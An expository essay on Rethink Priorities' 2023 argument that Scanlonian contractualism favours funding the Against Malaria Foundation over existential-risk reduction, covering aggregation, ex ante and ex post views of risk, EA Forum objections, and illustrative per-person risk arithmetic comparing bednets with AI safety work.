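# Rethink Priorities on contractualism and the choice between bednets and existential-risk reduction

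## The 2023 project and the moral theory it applied

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* is an October 2023 essay by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator. It concerns a donor's choice between the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds insecticide-treated bednets, and work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Near the start, Fischer and his collaborator ask the reader to imagine facing a desperately poor parent whose child may die because the reader moved money from bednets to existential-risk work, and to consider what to say to that parent. They allow that a good answer may exist but doubt that it would be easy to give. They think anyone who feels obliged to look for one already feels the pull of contractualism, the moral theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is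 wrong if and because it cannot be justified to each person it affects.

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that works with foundations and non-profits on how to do good at scale. Many of its readers belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out where their money and careers will help most. Rethink Priorities' essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF* also appeared on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, where readers were arguing about it by 15 October. One commenter complained that the title overstated what the text showed, and Fischer agreed. Fischer wrote that a more accurate title would refer only to our duties to aid distant strangers, and would say that we should "probably" discharge them through "high impact, high confidence interventions like AMF".

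The essay belongs to a series called "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation", or CURVE. Rethink Priorities used the series to test two claims: that donors should maximize expected value, and that doing so means prioritizing existential risk above everything else. *The CURVE Sequence* lists the other reports. Two examine how various kinds of risk aversion affect a donor's priorities, the first for animals that may not be sentient and the second across causes in general. Four more examine the case for existential-risk work: one counts only the next few generations, one examines the hypothesis that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, one varies the level of risk and the growth of population, and one estimates how uncertainty grows with time. The remaining two pieces are an adjustable cost-effectiveness model and an essay on how Rethink Priorities should make its own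 decisions.

### Expected value and the size of the future

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can make only one of two grants. The first will certainly save 200 lives. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives and will otherwise achieve nothing. The second grant's expected value is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives, so a donor who maximizes expected value picks it, despite knowing that it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of failing.

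Under this rule, a proportionally larger benefit can make up for any reduction in probability, and the future could contain a very large number of lives. If ten billion people are alive at any one time and each lives for a century, another million years of humanity would contain a hundred trillion lives. A grant with one chance in a billion of securing that future would have an expected value of 100,000 lives, 500 times the value of the certain option above. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the pattern Rethink Priorities describes, in which actions with a low chance of bringing about a good and populous future tend to beat surer ways of helping people alive now.

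Rethink Priorities grants that strong philosophical arguments support maximizing expected value, but points out that the rule has a strange implication. If a stranger claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today, you should hand it over, as long as you give the story any chance at all and the promised reward is big enough. A donor who rejects this conclusion can change the decision theory and adopt some form of risk aversion. Or the donor can question the underlying moral theory and give some weight to a view on which our responsibilities to other people often forbid us to maximize value. The contractualism essay takes the second approach.

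### Scanlon's theory

Scanlon gave contractualism its standard statement in a 1998 book, *What We Owe to Each Other*. The theory's central thesis is that an act is wrong because we cannot justify it to others. Most moral philosophers would accept that wrong acts are the ones we cannot justify to others, but they need not accept Scanlon's explanation. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, will say that an act's failure to maximize welfare makes it both wrong and impossible to justify.

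A second thesis explains justifiability through principles, which are general rules about what counts as a sufficient reason for acting in a certain way. You cannot justify an act to others if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Reasonable rejection is subject to two restrictions. First, a person may object only for personal reasons, which concern their own well-being, claims or status, so five people cannot pool their objections into a bigger one. Second, a burden alone is not enough for rejection, since every alternative principle might burden somebody else far more. The objector has to show that the burden is heavy compared with what any other single person would bear under some alternative. This is called pairwise comparison because it weighs one person's complaint against another individual's rather than a group's total.

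Contractualism, as Scanlon means it, concerns facts about what reasons people have, not an actual or hypothetical agreement. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, half regrets the name because it suggests such an agreement. The same paper describes the theory's main attraction. An account of morality should tell us which acts are wrong and why we should care, and Scanlon's answer to the second question is that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons seriously.

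Scanlon offers this as an account of only the part of morality that concerns what people owe each other. A forum commenter thought this limit alone undermined the essay's practical conclusion, since a donor wants to know what to do all things considered. Fischer replied that a contractualist could treat what we owe each other as the whole of morality or hold that it takes precedence over the rest when we deliberate. Both positions are possible, but both require the donor to accept claims that Scanlon's theory doesn't contain.

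The essay's central example comes from Scanlon. Jones, a technician, has touched exposed wires in the room from which the World Cup final is being broadcast, and is suffering very painful shocks. You can free Jones only by switching off the equipment, which will make millions of viewers miss ten minutes of the match. Suppose Jones's ordeal is as bad as 100,000 viewers each missing those ten minutes. Anyone who adds up the losses will leave Jones on the wires once the audience exceeds 100,000.

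A contractualist instead works through candidate principles, of which Rethink Priorities considers four. The first three require you, respectively, to do whatever makes things go best, to help the most people, and to prevent serious harm unless doing so brings misfortune to others. All three would leave Jones where he is, and he can object to each because his agony would continue. The fourth requires you to prevent serious harm to a few people even if doing so slightly inconveniences many others. The viewers can object to this one, but each would lose only ten minutes of football. Jones's objection is far stronger than any single viewer's, however many viewers there are. The contractualist therefore rejects the first three principles and accepts the fourth, so you must switch off the broadcast.

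Scanlon would still free Jones, but no longer by strictly pairwise comparison, which he now calls a mistake. He thinks a person who wants to reject a principle ought to consider the reasons of everybody on the other side, and those reasons can add up for the person considering them. For example, a father's reasons for going home early add up when his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. Jones is still protected on the newer account because reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to whether to relieve someone's great pain. Scanlon admits to having no general account of when a reason is relevant, so the theory gives a clear verdict in Jones's case but a much less clear one in intermediate cases.

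### From principles to claims

Fischer and the collaborator first explain the theory in Scanlon's terms, then switch from principles to claims. A claim is one person's moral call on your help, and it is stronger the more your help would benefit that person. Jones's claim to rescue is far stronger than any viewer's claim to an unbroken match, so you should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers there are.

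A reader posting as Zach objected to the change of vocabulary. Zach wrote that Scanlon's theory is about reasonable rejection, and that deriving principles is much more central to it than comparing claims to aid. Zach added that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on contractualism does not use the word "claim" in the relevant sense. Fischer answered that the second part of the essay covers the point explicitly, and that the executive summary language Zach had picked out was a simplification.

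The simplification is harmless in Jones's case, since both methods support pressing the off switch. Scanlon's recent paper gives some reason to worry about other cases. In one example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Grey could give up an organ, and a few years of life, so that White would gain many more years. If we compare only what each stands to gain or lose from this one act, White seems to have the stronger claim. Scanlon thinks Grey may still keep the organ, because everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own body, and because under a principle of compulsory giving White might soon have to pass the organ on to someone else. This particular gap between claims and principles matters little to a donor with a fixed sum to give away, who gives up the money whichever charity gets it.

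A more important gap concerns the difference between assessing single acts and assessing principles. Parfit observed that one polluting act may shorten other people's lives by less than a minute each, while many such acts together seriously harm every one of them. Scanlon counts such accumulation within a single life as a reason to assess principles as well as acts. One donation to existential-risk work changes any given person's chance of survival very slightly, so that person's claim on the donation is slight. A principle that let every donor ignore such small changes could leave the same person in considerable danger, and the objection to the principle would be correspondingly stronger. The same reasoning also helps the child without a bednet, so it does not settle which cause to fund. But the answer may depend on whether we assess one gift or a general policy of giving, which is easy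 to overlook when the discussion is framed in terms of claims.

### Adding people up, and judging risks

Aggregation, a term that recurs in the debate about the essay, means adding up different people's claims so that many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. Someone who aggregates without limit would let one person die to spare a large enough crowd one papercut each.

Limited aggregation allows weaker claims to be added together only when each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, saving a large number of people from permanent paraplegia might justify letting one person die, but preventing any number of papercuts could not. Rethink Priorities intends its argument to work with limited aggregation or with none, which has proved useful because Scanlon has moved towards letting numbers count.

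The other two terms, ex ante and ex post, concern risk. Judging an act ex ante means asking how it changes each particular person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judging it ex post means considering the claims of whoever would end up harmed or helped, discounted by how unlikely that outcome is. Suppose a disease will put each of 100 million people in bed for a month, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one recipient in ten million. Ex ante, each person may have good reason to want the vaccine. Ex post, some recipients will almost certainly die, probably around ten, and each will lose their life so that others can avoid a month's illness. In a pairwise comparison, the claim of someone who dies outweighs the claim of anyone spared the illness, so the programme looks wrong.

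Fischer and the collaborator adopt the ex ante version, and cite the philosopher Johann Frick's point that it can defend mass vaccination where the ex post version struggles. They define the strength of a claim to match. For any person *i*, it depends at least partly on this difference:

EV*ᵢ*(you act) − EV*ᵢ*(you do not act)

where EV*ᵢ* is the expected value for that person alone. They say openly that this departs from Scanlon, whom they read as an ex post contractualist, and they note that Emma Curran, another philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion from the ex post side. Neither version comes free. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma: ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, while a fully ex ante theory may end up recommending much the same thing as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds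 everyone's gains and losses together.

### Claims addressed per dollar

Effective altruists usually measure a charity by something like the welfare it produces per dollar, compared with what would have happened without the money. According to Rethink Priorities, a contractualist who maximizes anything should instead maximize the number of "relevant strength-weighted moral claims" each dollar addresses, where stronger claims count for more.

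Suppose a million dollars could lower the risk of death by ten percentage points for each of 100 people, or by one in a million for each of eight billion people. The first grant would save ten lives in expectation and the second would save 8,000, so the second produces 800 times as much welfare per dollar. But each of the 100 people has a claim to a much larger reduction in risk, and that claim is 100,000 times stronger than the claim of anyone in the larger group.

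The new measure adds up only the expected gains of people whose claims are "relevant". Without that restriction, it would equal the total expected gain, and the two measures would rank the grants identically. A contractualist first sets aside the claims that are too weak to compete with the strongest ones, then counts the rest. Numbers still matter among the remaining claims. A contractualist who can help one more very badly off stranger at no extra cost should do so, because they could not justify to that stranger a decision to leave them out. This is how the essay arrives at AMF without appealing to the total healthy years that bednets add.

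When asked on the forum how to choose between similar health programmes, Fischer suggested multiplying the probability of the harm by the probability of making a difference and the size of the benefit, to see who has the strongest claim. Fischer said that when the harms are alike, the results look very similar to what effective altruists already do. But in the same reply, Fischer described the aim as minimizing the greatest strength-weighted complaint that anyone might have, which differs from maximizing the claims addressed per dollar. A very expensive cure for one dying patient could be the best choice under the first aim and a poor one under the second. Fischer partly addressed this problem in another reply by saying that, other things being equal, people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small ones.

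## Why one strong claim is said to outweigh many weak ones

Rethink Priorities argues for bednets in three steps. Step 1 compares harms of different sizes, Step 2 extends the comparison to risks of different sizes, and Step 3 is an empirical claim about how much each kind of donation helps individuals. Steps 1 and 2 are moral premises, and a donor who rejects either one can accept Step 3 and still fund existential-risk work.

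### Step 1: grave harms and tiny harms

According to Step 1, a contractualist should prevent a few grave harms rather than a far larger number of tiny ones, when all of them are certain to happen unless you act. The supporting example is Jones, a technician who will keep suffering electric shocks during the World Cup final unless someone switches off the broadcast to millions of viewers. Switching it off is harder to justify than choosing between charities, because it causes the viewers' loss, whereas a donor only fails to prevent one. If we may inflict millions of small harms to end Jones's agony, we may surely allow millions of small harms in order to prevent a grave one.

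The premise allows the person with the most at stake to lose in some cases. Fischer and the collaborator accept that you might spare a million people shocks slightly milder than Jones's rather than spare Jones. They borrow Scanlon's tie-breaker argument to explain how numbers could matter in a theory that compares people one at a time. Suppose you can save either one person or two others from death, and all three have equally strong claims. If you save the one, or toss a coin, you do what you might have done had only one of the two been there. The other can complain that their presence made no difference. So you should save the two, even though nobody has added their claims together.

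The essay extends this reasoning to Death/Paraplegia, in which you can save either Nora from death or *n* other people from permanent paraplegia. When *n* is 1, you should save Nora. When *n* is 2, the additional person could complain if you still just saved Nora, so you must do something that reflects their presence, such as holding a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. Each further person brings you closer to saving the group, and the essay claims that eventually you should save the group outright.

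This extension is weaker than the original argument. Scanlon's additional person breaks a tie, but here there is no tie, because Nora's claim is stronger than any rival's. One forum commenter similarly objected that you have not ignored anybody if you notice a second, weaker claim and still side with the stronger one. And even if each new person must shift the decision towards the group, it doesn't follow that a large enough group must be saved. A lottery could give the group a chance of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 9), which rises with each person added but never reaches certainty.

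The same reasoning would seem to apply if the *n* people faced papercuts. Fischer and the collaborator avoid that result by treating a papercut as irrelevant when compared with a death. The distinction is plausible, but it comes from a separate judgement about relevance, not from the tie-breaker, and the essay offers no general test of relevance.

A contractualist could instead refuse to let numbers count at all. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from a case by the philosopher John Taurek, in which one person, David, needs all of your supply of a drug and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that saving the five is better than saving David, because the larger number of survivors is not better for anyone. Moreno concludes that such a view probably does not support strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far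 future matter most in our decisions, and that it favours the near and medium term instead.

### Step 2: large risks and tiny risks

Step 2 treats risks of harm the same way Step 1 treats harms. In the essay's example, Different Probabilities, Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping Amy averts 0.5 deaths in expectation, and helping the others averts 2. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, and according to the essay it probably wins, because each of the other claims is about as weak next to hers as a claim to ten minutes of football is next to Jones's claim to be spared the shocks.

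The comparison with football is questionable. If you help Amy and the 200 risks are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 people will die, whereas no viewer would have suffered anything worse than annoyance. Fischer and the collaborator do let numbers count when the risks are closer in size. They would allow you to help 1,000 people who each have a 0.49 chance of death rather than one person with a 0.5 chance. They do not say where between 0.49 and 0.01 the weaker claims stop mattering.

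Amy wins only if we judge claims ex ante, and the essay defends judging them this way with Frick's argument about vaccination. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, gives a simplified version. A million children will die unless all of them receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails in 1% of cases, so 10,000 children will die, but nobody can know which. Vaccine B always works against the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a certain gene, and we know who they are. Ex post, the programmes look identical, since each leaves 10,000 dead. Ex ante, vaccine A leaves every child with a 1% risk, while vaccine B means certain death for particular children, so we should choose A, as most people would agree.

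Other cases suggest the opposite lesson. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which a government must release a hazard over Florida or California to stop a pathogen that would kill millions. If it chooses Florida, Bob Johnson will lose a leg. If it chooses California, exactly one of forty million residents will die because of a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace in time. Each Californian's risk of death is one in forty million, which is trivial compared with the certain loss of a leg. The usual ex ante view would therefore let a person die to save Bob's leg.

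Steuwer responds by changing whose prospects count. The Californian with the predisposition is already certain to die, and so has a full-strength claim even though nobody knows who they are. But if a giant roulette wheel picks the victim after the decision, nobody is certain to die when the decision is made, and Steuwer's view again permits the death, while Otsuka would still sacrifice the leg. The revision also does little to strengthen the case for bednets, since chance events that haven't happened yet, such as mosquito bites, help determine which children would die without one.

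### Mary and the two missiles

Readers on the EA Forum raised the same difficulty, known as the statistical lives problem, which is that ex ante views save one identified person over any number of people whose identities are unknown in advance. One commenter imagined Mary, who will almost certainly die of a rare disease unless somebody spends a billion dollars on a cure. That is about three dollars per American, which is also close to the price of a bednet. If a bednet lowers its recipient's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, a figure the commenter later called too high for the average recipient, then no recipient's claim is nearly as strong as Mary's. A contractualist should therefore apparently cure Mary and forgo hundreds of millions of bednets, which might have saved many thousands of lives.

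Another commenter gave a version of the example without money. One missile will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and a second will kill 1,000 residents of large cities, though nobody knows which 1,000. You can shoot down only one. If the cities hold 100 million people, each resident's risk is 1 in 100,000, and under the ex ante view you should save Bob. The same would be true if the second missile killed far more people, as long as enough people shared the risk to keep each person's risk small.

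These cases count against the essay's conclusion as well as its moral theory. A bednet charity can be almost certain of saving many lives without being able to say whose, so the people AMF saves resemble the people in the cities. The commenter who invented Mary therefore doubted that contractualism supports funding AMF, and thought it would favour much more expensive ways of saving people we can identify.

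Fischer endorsed a suggestion from a commenter named Michael that deaths might be relevant to other deaths whatever their probability. Many small reductions in the risk of death could then add up to outweigh Mary's claim. This preserves the case for bednets but undermines Step 2. If a 0.3-point reduction is relevant to Mary's reduction of nearly 100 points, then a 1-point reduction must be relevant to Amy's 50-point reduction, because the weaker claim is larger in her case and the stronger one is smaller. The 200 people's reductions add up to four times Amy's, so they should get the help instead. Michael's suggestion would also let tiny reductions in extinction risk add up across billions of people. Fischer needs a cut-off that admits bednets and excludes existential-risk work, but any such cut-off will conflict with the essay's verdict about Amy.

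Fischer also proposed comparing only the options that a philanthropist takes seriously. Few donors are considering a billion-dollar cure, so this would exclude curing Mary. It would less easily exclude cheaper ways of helping identified people, such as paying for a particular child's operation, because donors often take those seriously. Fischer acknowledged that the list might contain only options with high expected value. In that case, contractualism would only rank charities already selected by a different standard.

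Fischer called the statistical lives problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", arguing that our considered moral judgements conflict and that people who insist on perfect consistency end up accepting implications that ought to horrify them. Fischer would rather consult several flawed theories, and finds the ex ante view's idea of protecting the people we know to be most vulnerable compelling. Jakob, a commenter who was writing a paper on limited aggregation, answered that the problem is as close to a knock-down argument as moral philosophy gets, and knew of no advocate of the ex ante view who accepts the implication. Fischer's point is a fair reason not to dismiss the view entirely, but it is no reason to think the view recommends bednets.

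Frick does not accept the implication either. According to Heikkinen, Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, so the number of lives at stake can also matter. This pluralism helps with the missile case but weakens the case against existential-risk work. In Heikkinen's example, Sarah can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI. For the pluralist to favor GiveDirectly, Heikkinen has to stipulate that the AI research has higher expected value, but not overwhelmingly higher. Strong longtermists think the difference is often overwhelming.

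The ex ante view also has odd implications for charity research, because the same final position can be wrong or permissible depending on how you reach it. In a commenter's example, you are certain to help A, then consider investigating whether to help B or C instead. If each then has a one-in-three chance of your help, A loses about 67 percentage points while B and C gain only 33 each. A has the strongest complaint, so you should not investigate. But if you first consider only B, A loses 50 points and B gains 50, which is permissible. If you then add C, C gains 33 points and the others lose only 17 each, so you are required to consider C as well.

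### People one knows and people one has wronged

If certainty matters so much, a contractualist might do better to help people nearby. Jakob suggested that needy people in the donor's own community could have stronger claims than AMF's beneficiaries, even if the money did each of them a hundred times less good, because each would be far more likely to receive something. Fischer agreed that contractualism might call for different priorities, even within global health. He thought it would be surprising if effective altruists had already found the best portfolio for contractualists, since they had never aimed to find it.

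The essay considers whether duties to particular people would take priority. It doubts that shared citizenship could justify helping homeless people in a rich country over much worse-off people abroad, though it allows that helping the homeless might well take priority over existential-risk work. It tests claims of justice with a case called Window/Agony, in which Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonizing death. Ann has a valid claim to the repair, but Bill should save Carl. The essay concludes that claims of justice do not automatically override claims of need, and applies the point to reparations for American slavery.

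Bill should certainly save Carl, but Carl is unlike someone who receives a bednet, because he is an identified person who will die without help. The essay compares reparations with the claim of a child who would die from malaria without aid, but no donor can identify that child in advance. On the ex ante view, the claim belongs to a child whose risk of death falls somewhat. That claim may still outweigh a claim over a broken window, but it is much less clear whether it outweighs a strong claim to compensation for a serious wrong, and Window/Agony does not help us decide.

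### Curran's ex post argument

A contractualist could avoid the statistical lives problem by judging claims ex post, as Scanlon does. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that this would not usually help the case for existential-risk work. She imagines Arthur, a philanthropist who can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives or AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation.

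Ex ante, each patient's claim is about two million times stronger than any citizen's. Curran proposes the Sacrifice Test, drawn from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, to determine whether the citizens' claims are still relevant. One person's complaint is relevant to another's only if the first person could permissibly refuse to bear their own harm to spare the other theirs. For example, you may refuse to die to save a stranger, but not to put up with a sore throat. In Curran's case Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He would run a very small risk of being hit by a car if he crossed to help. Most people think Harry must cross, so tiny risks of death fail the test against large ones. Curran grants that some people react differently to abstract lotteries, but she trusts everyday cases more.

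The Sacrifice Test may give Fischer's argument the cut-off it lacks. A person might well be entitled to refuse a 1-in-300 risk of death to save a stranger, but nobody could reasonably refuse a risk of five in ten million. So bednets could still compete with Mary, while Arthur's AI research could not. However, passing the test is necessary for relevance but not sufficient, and Amy's case is again a problem. Many people would think Harry entitled to refuse a 1-in-100 risk of death, even to remove someone else's 50% chance of dying, so the 200 people's claims may also pass.

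Ex post, the result depends on whether the citizens' risks are independent. If they were, about 100 citizens would die without the research and about 50 with it. Steuwer suggests listing the citizens from worst off to best off in each possible outcome. Whoever comes 75th will almost certainly die without the research and almost certainly live with it, so that person's claim is about as strong as a patient's. There would be roughly 50 such claims against the patients' ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

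An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is different because the risks are correlated, so either all 100 million die or nobody does. Each person on the list, including the 75th, dies only if the whole country does, and the research lowers the chance of that by five in ten million. There are therefore 100 million extremely weak claims and no strong ones, and a contractualist who compares people in pairs must save the patients. Curran thinks a contractualist who accepts limited aggregation must do so too, since Arthur cannot tell the patients that he expects anybody to die if he helps them.

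Curran answers the objection that many catastrophic risks are much higher than one in a million. She argues that the claims are weak because the reduction in risk is small, and that we rarely influence the distant future with much certainty, whatever the initial level of risk. She allows exceptions for reliable measures such as leaving money in trust, and possibly for future people who are likely to be so badly off that their claims deserve extra weight. Her answer is persuasive about the distant future, but it depends on an empirical generalization that would not apply to a large enough reduction in a near-term risk.

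Another objection concerns the order of the calculation. If we first ask whether the harms are relevant to each other, and only then discount for probability, deaths from AI are relevant to the patients' deaths, and Arthur may add them up. Curran replies with a proposed flight path that would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. Inconvenience is irrelevant to death, so under this procedure we could never approve the route, however small the risk. That is a serious problem for anyone who applies the procedure in every case.

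### Replies that keep limited aggregation

Tomi Francis, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has tried to combine limited aggregation with concern about small risks. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than prevent the same harm to a few who would otherwise certainly suffer it. This contradicts the most popular ex ante and ex post views. Francis objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to identified victims and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that nobody experiences the sum of different people's losses. Francis's alternative distinguishes three senses in which a claim can be strong. If it succeeds, a contractualist can put Jones ahead of the football audience without ignoring every small risk of death. But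 the conclusion covers only some cases, so a donor would still have to show that a particular existential-risk grant is among them.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against limits on aggregation rather than accommodate them, because almost every intervention they propose offers either small benefits to many people or a tiny chance of large ones. Curran acknowledges that readers may take her argument as evidence against such limits. She notes that the same reasoning might require us to neglect protection against natural disasters, though she thinks a plausible theory should at least permit such protection. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently permit it while forbidding us to let one person die to spare a crowd some inconvenience.

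Some opponents of longtermism hold that it would be false even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that rejecting longtermism in this way has severe theoretical drawbacks, probably worse than those of accepting it. He argues that critics would do better to rely on facts about what we can achieve.

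## How much each kind of giving changes one person's chances

Step 3 of Rethink Priorities' argument is the factual premise that bednets lower some people's risk of death by much more than existential-risk work lowers anyone's. This would be obvious if a donor could give 1,000 nets to 1,000 people who would otherwise certainly die of malaria. Giving to AMF is more like sending nets to people picked at random from a large region, so it lowers any one person's risk only modestly. To support Step 3, Rethink Priorities must show that existential-risk work does far less than this for any individual, whether that person is alive now or might live in the future.

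### People who do not exist yet

The argument about future people starts from how unlikely any particular person is to be born. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has about 700 quadrillion possible combinations of sperm and egg. Nobody knows who the couples of the distant future will be, either. Each possible person's expected gain from a grant is the grant's effect on extinction risk multiplied by that person's tiny chance of existing, so each has almost no claim on the money. Rethink Priorities points out that recognizing even these small claims is generous to existential-risk work, since many philosophers deny that merely possible people have any claims.

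One objection is that we owe justification to future people too. If humanity survives, somebody will be alive in 2200, and we can consider their interests without knowing who they are. Rethink Priorities replies that contractualism is meant to explain why we care about morality, and that most people do not care about justifying themselves to people who might live in the far future. Extending the theory to them would separate it from the motive that made it attractive.

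This reply is weak. Scanlon's theory concerns what we have reason to care about, and widespread indifference does not show that we lack a reason. Many people are also indifferent to strangers on other continents, yet Fischer and the collaborator would not conclude that a child there has no claim to a bednet. The reply also covers only the far future, and many people do care about those who will be born in the next few decades.

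The conclusion can hold without it. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaint as people alive today, and that our choices do not affect how many there will be. She still finds their complaints extremely weak, again because we have so little reliable control over the distant future. Her case Chancy Treatment resembles Arthur's choice between patients and AI research. Judged ex ante, a near-certain cure for one man takes priority over a pill that removes a 0.005% risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people.

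Curran also asks which long-term projects a contractualist could support. We might be reasonably confident that funding research, public health or literacy would speed up human progress, but a five-year head start would probably improve each future life only slightly. Earthquake-resistant buildings do better on an ex post view, because we know they work, and the longer they stand, the more likely they are to go through an earthquake. A longer time frame doesn't help a project whose effectiveness is in doubt, and Curran thinks this is true of most attempts to prevent distant catastrophes.

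Readers on the EA Forum objected that discounting people in this way also has strange results in everyday cases. In a case from Parfit, a camper leaves broken glass in the woods, and twenty years later a child steps on it. A commenter named Eli observed that any given person was very unlikely to be hurt, so nobody seems to have had a serious claim that the camper bury the glass. The difficulty remains if the victim is an adult who was already alive when the camper left. Fischer answered that a contractualist could call the camper callous or indecent, but could not put the child's claim ahead of a present person's weighty interests if the two conflicted. That answer faults the camper's character but leaves out the most obvious complaint, which is the injured child's.

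Eli also asked about climate change and war between great powers, where one person's efforts barely affect anyone else's prospects. Fischer thought it plausible that we do not owe anybody such work when we could help starving children instead. Eli found this bizarre, because if everyone accepted it, climate scientists would leave their field to earn money for AMF. Another commenter replied that AMF would soon run out of people who needed nets, though helping victims like Mary could still use up almost unlimited money.

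A commenter named David applied the argument to a single life. He could become any of countless people by next year, each very unlikely, so it might seem that none of them has much of a claim. Fischer replied that these are all the same person with different traits, whereas two possible children are two different people. This answers the puzzle about David's own future. But David also pointed out that we buy insurance without knowing which future we will face, and asked why the claims of possible future people should not likewise add up to the claim of one whole person. This question repeats the earlier objection about future people "whoever they turn out to be", which the distinction between persons and traits does not answer.

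### The concession about AI

Existential-risk work also protects everyone alive today, and their existence is not in doubt. Rethink Priorities concedes that if AI is likely enough to cause extinction, and a donor can reduce the danger enough, work on AI "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism".

In 2023 Fischer and the collaborator gave three reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. The catastrophe would have to come soon enough to kill people already alive. A project might lower the risk by only one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. Experts also disagreed enormously about the chance of extinction from AI in the next few decades, and many of their estimates were very low. Fischer and the collaborator allowed that some readers' own estimates might favour AI work, but doubted that most readers' would.

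The basis-point figure could mean an absolute or a relative cut in risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an extinction-causing asteroid strike at one in a million, so no project could cut that risk by 1 in 10,000 in absolute terms. Perhaps the figure means removing one ten-thousandth of whatever risk exists. A project aimed at a 1-in-30 risk, Ord's highest estimate for a man-made threat other than AI, would then lower each person's chance of death by only 1 in 300,000, a thirtieth of the reduction under the absolute reading.

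### Malaria and AI, person by person

On the forum, Michael used 2023 figures from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends AMF, to estimate that malaria kills under 0.3% of people per year where AMF works. A net lasts about two years, so Michael concluded that it can lower the average recipient's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

An absolute cut of one basis point in extinction risk lowers each person's risk by 0.01 percentage points, 60 times less than the 0.6 points a bednet can provide. But it applies to eight billion people, so it averts about 800,000 deaths in expectation. To match it, AMF would have to protect more than 130 million people by the full 0.6 points each. Someone maximizing expected value would fund the existential-risk project unless AMF could protect that many people for the same money, while a contractualist who follows Step 2 would buy the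 nets.

If the AI project instead cut everyone's risk by more than 0.6 points, it would be the better choice in a person-by-person comparison, because even the people who went without nets would gain more from it than they lost. A donor could then tell the desperately poor parent from the essay's introduction that the money had done more for their child than a net would have.

This arithmetic is only illustrative, and 0.6 points is a high estimate for the average recipient because it assumes that nets prevent every malaria death and that the donor knows who will receive them. If nets prevented half the deaths, and a gift could reach only half of the people who might receive a net, each person's expected gain would fall to 0.15 points.

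Some recipients could gain far more than average. Michael considered people with weak immune systems in areas with about 300 malaria cases a year per 1,000 residents. If such a person had a 50% chance of dying from an infection, protection could lower their risk of death by roughly 15 percentage points. Michael called this estimate naive because some people catch malaria more than once a year and vulnerable people may already have nets. But if a charity can identify such people, their claims are much harder to match with AI work.

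The size of the budget matters too. Michael thought $100,000 would pay for at most about two people to work on catastrophic risk for a year, and could hardly lower anyone's risk by a whole point, but was more hopeful about $100 million, roughly what the foundation Open Philanthropy was then giving through GiveWell each year. Suppose $100 million of AI work would cut everyone's risk of death by one point, and smaller sums would cut it by proportionally less.

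| Budget | Average net recipient | Recipient at very high risk | Everyone, from AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | up to 0.6 points | about 15 points | 0.001 points |
| $100 million | up to 0.6 points | about 15 points | 1 point |

More money for nets protects more people but does not protect each of them any better, whereas all the money spent on AI benefits the same eight billion people. Leaving aside recipients at very high risk, a foundation with $100 million should therefore fund AI work, while each of a thousand donors with $100,000 should buy nets. Together, the donors have as much to spend as the foundation, but if they all buy nets, the result will be worse for everyone, including the people who get the nets. This is the same problem as Eli's worry about climate change, and it is another reason to assess what donors do together as well as what each does alone.

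Curran suggests a way to do that, though only for ex post contractualists and with natural disasters in mind. A single flood defence may never save anyone, but a large programme of defences in different places very probably will. She compares the programme to buying tickets in many lotteries, where each winning ticket saves 100,000 people. With enough tickets, you can reasonably expect to win at least once. She doubts that this would justify work on catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that the programme would need an impractical number of projects. She also admits that this reasoning could justify a useless project just because it is part of a successful programme. So a donor who joins a large AI safety effort still needs reason to think that their own grant contributes to it.

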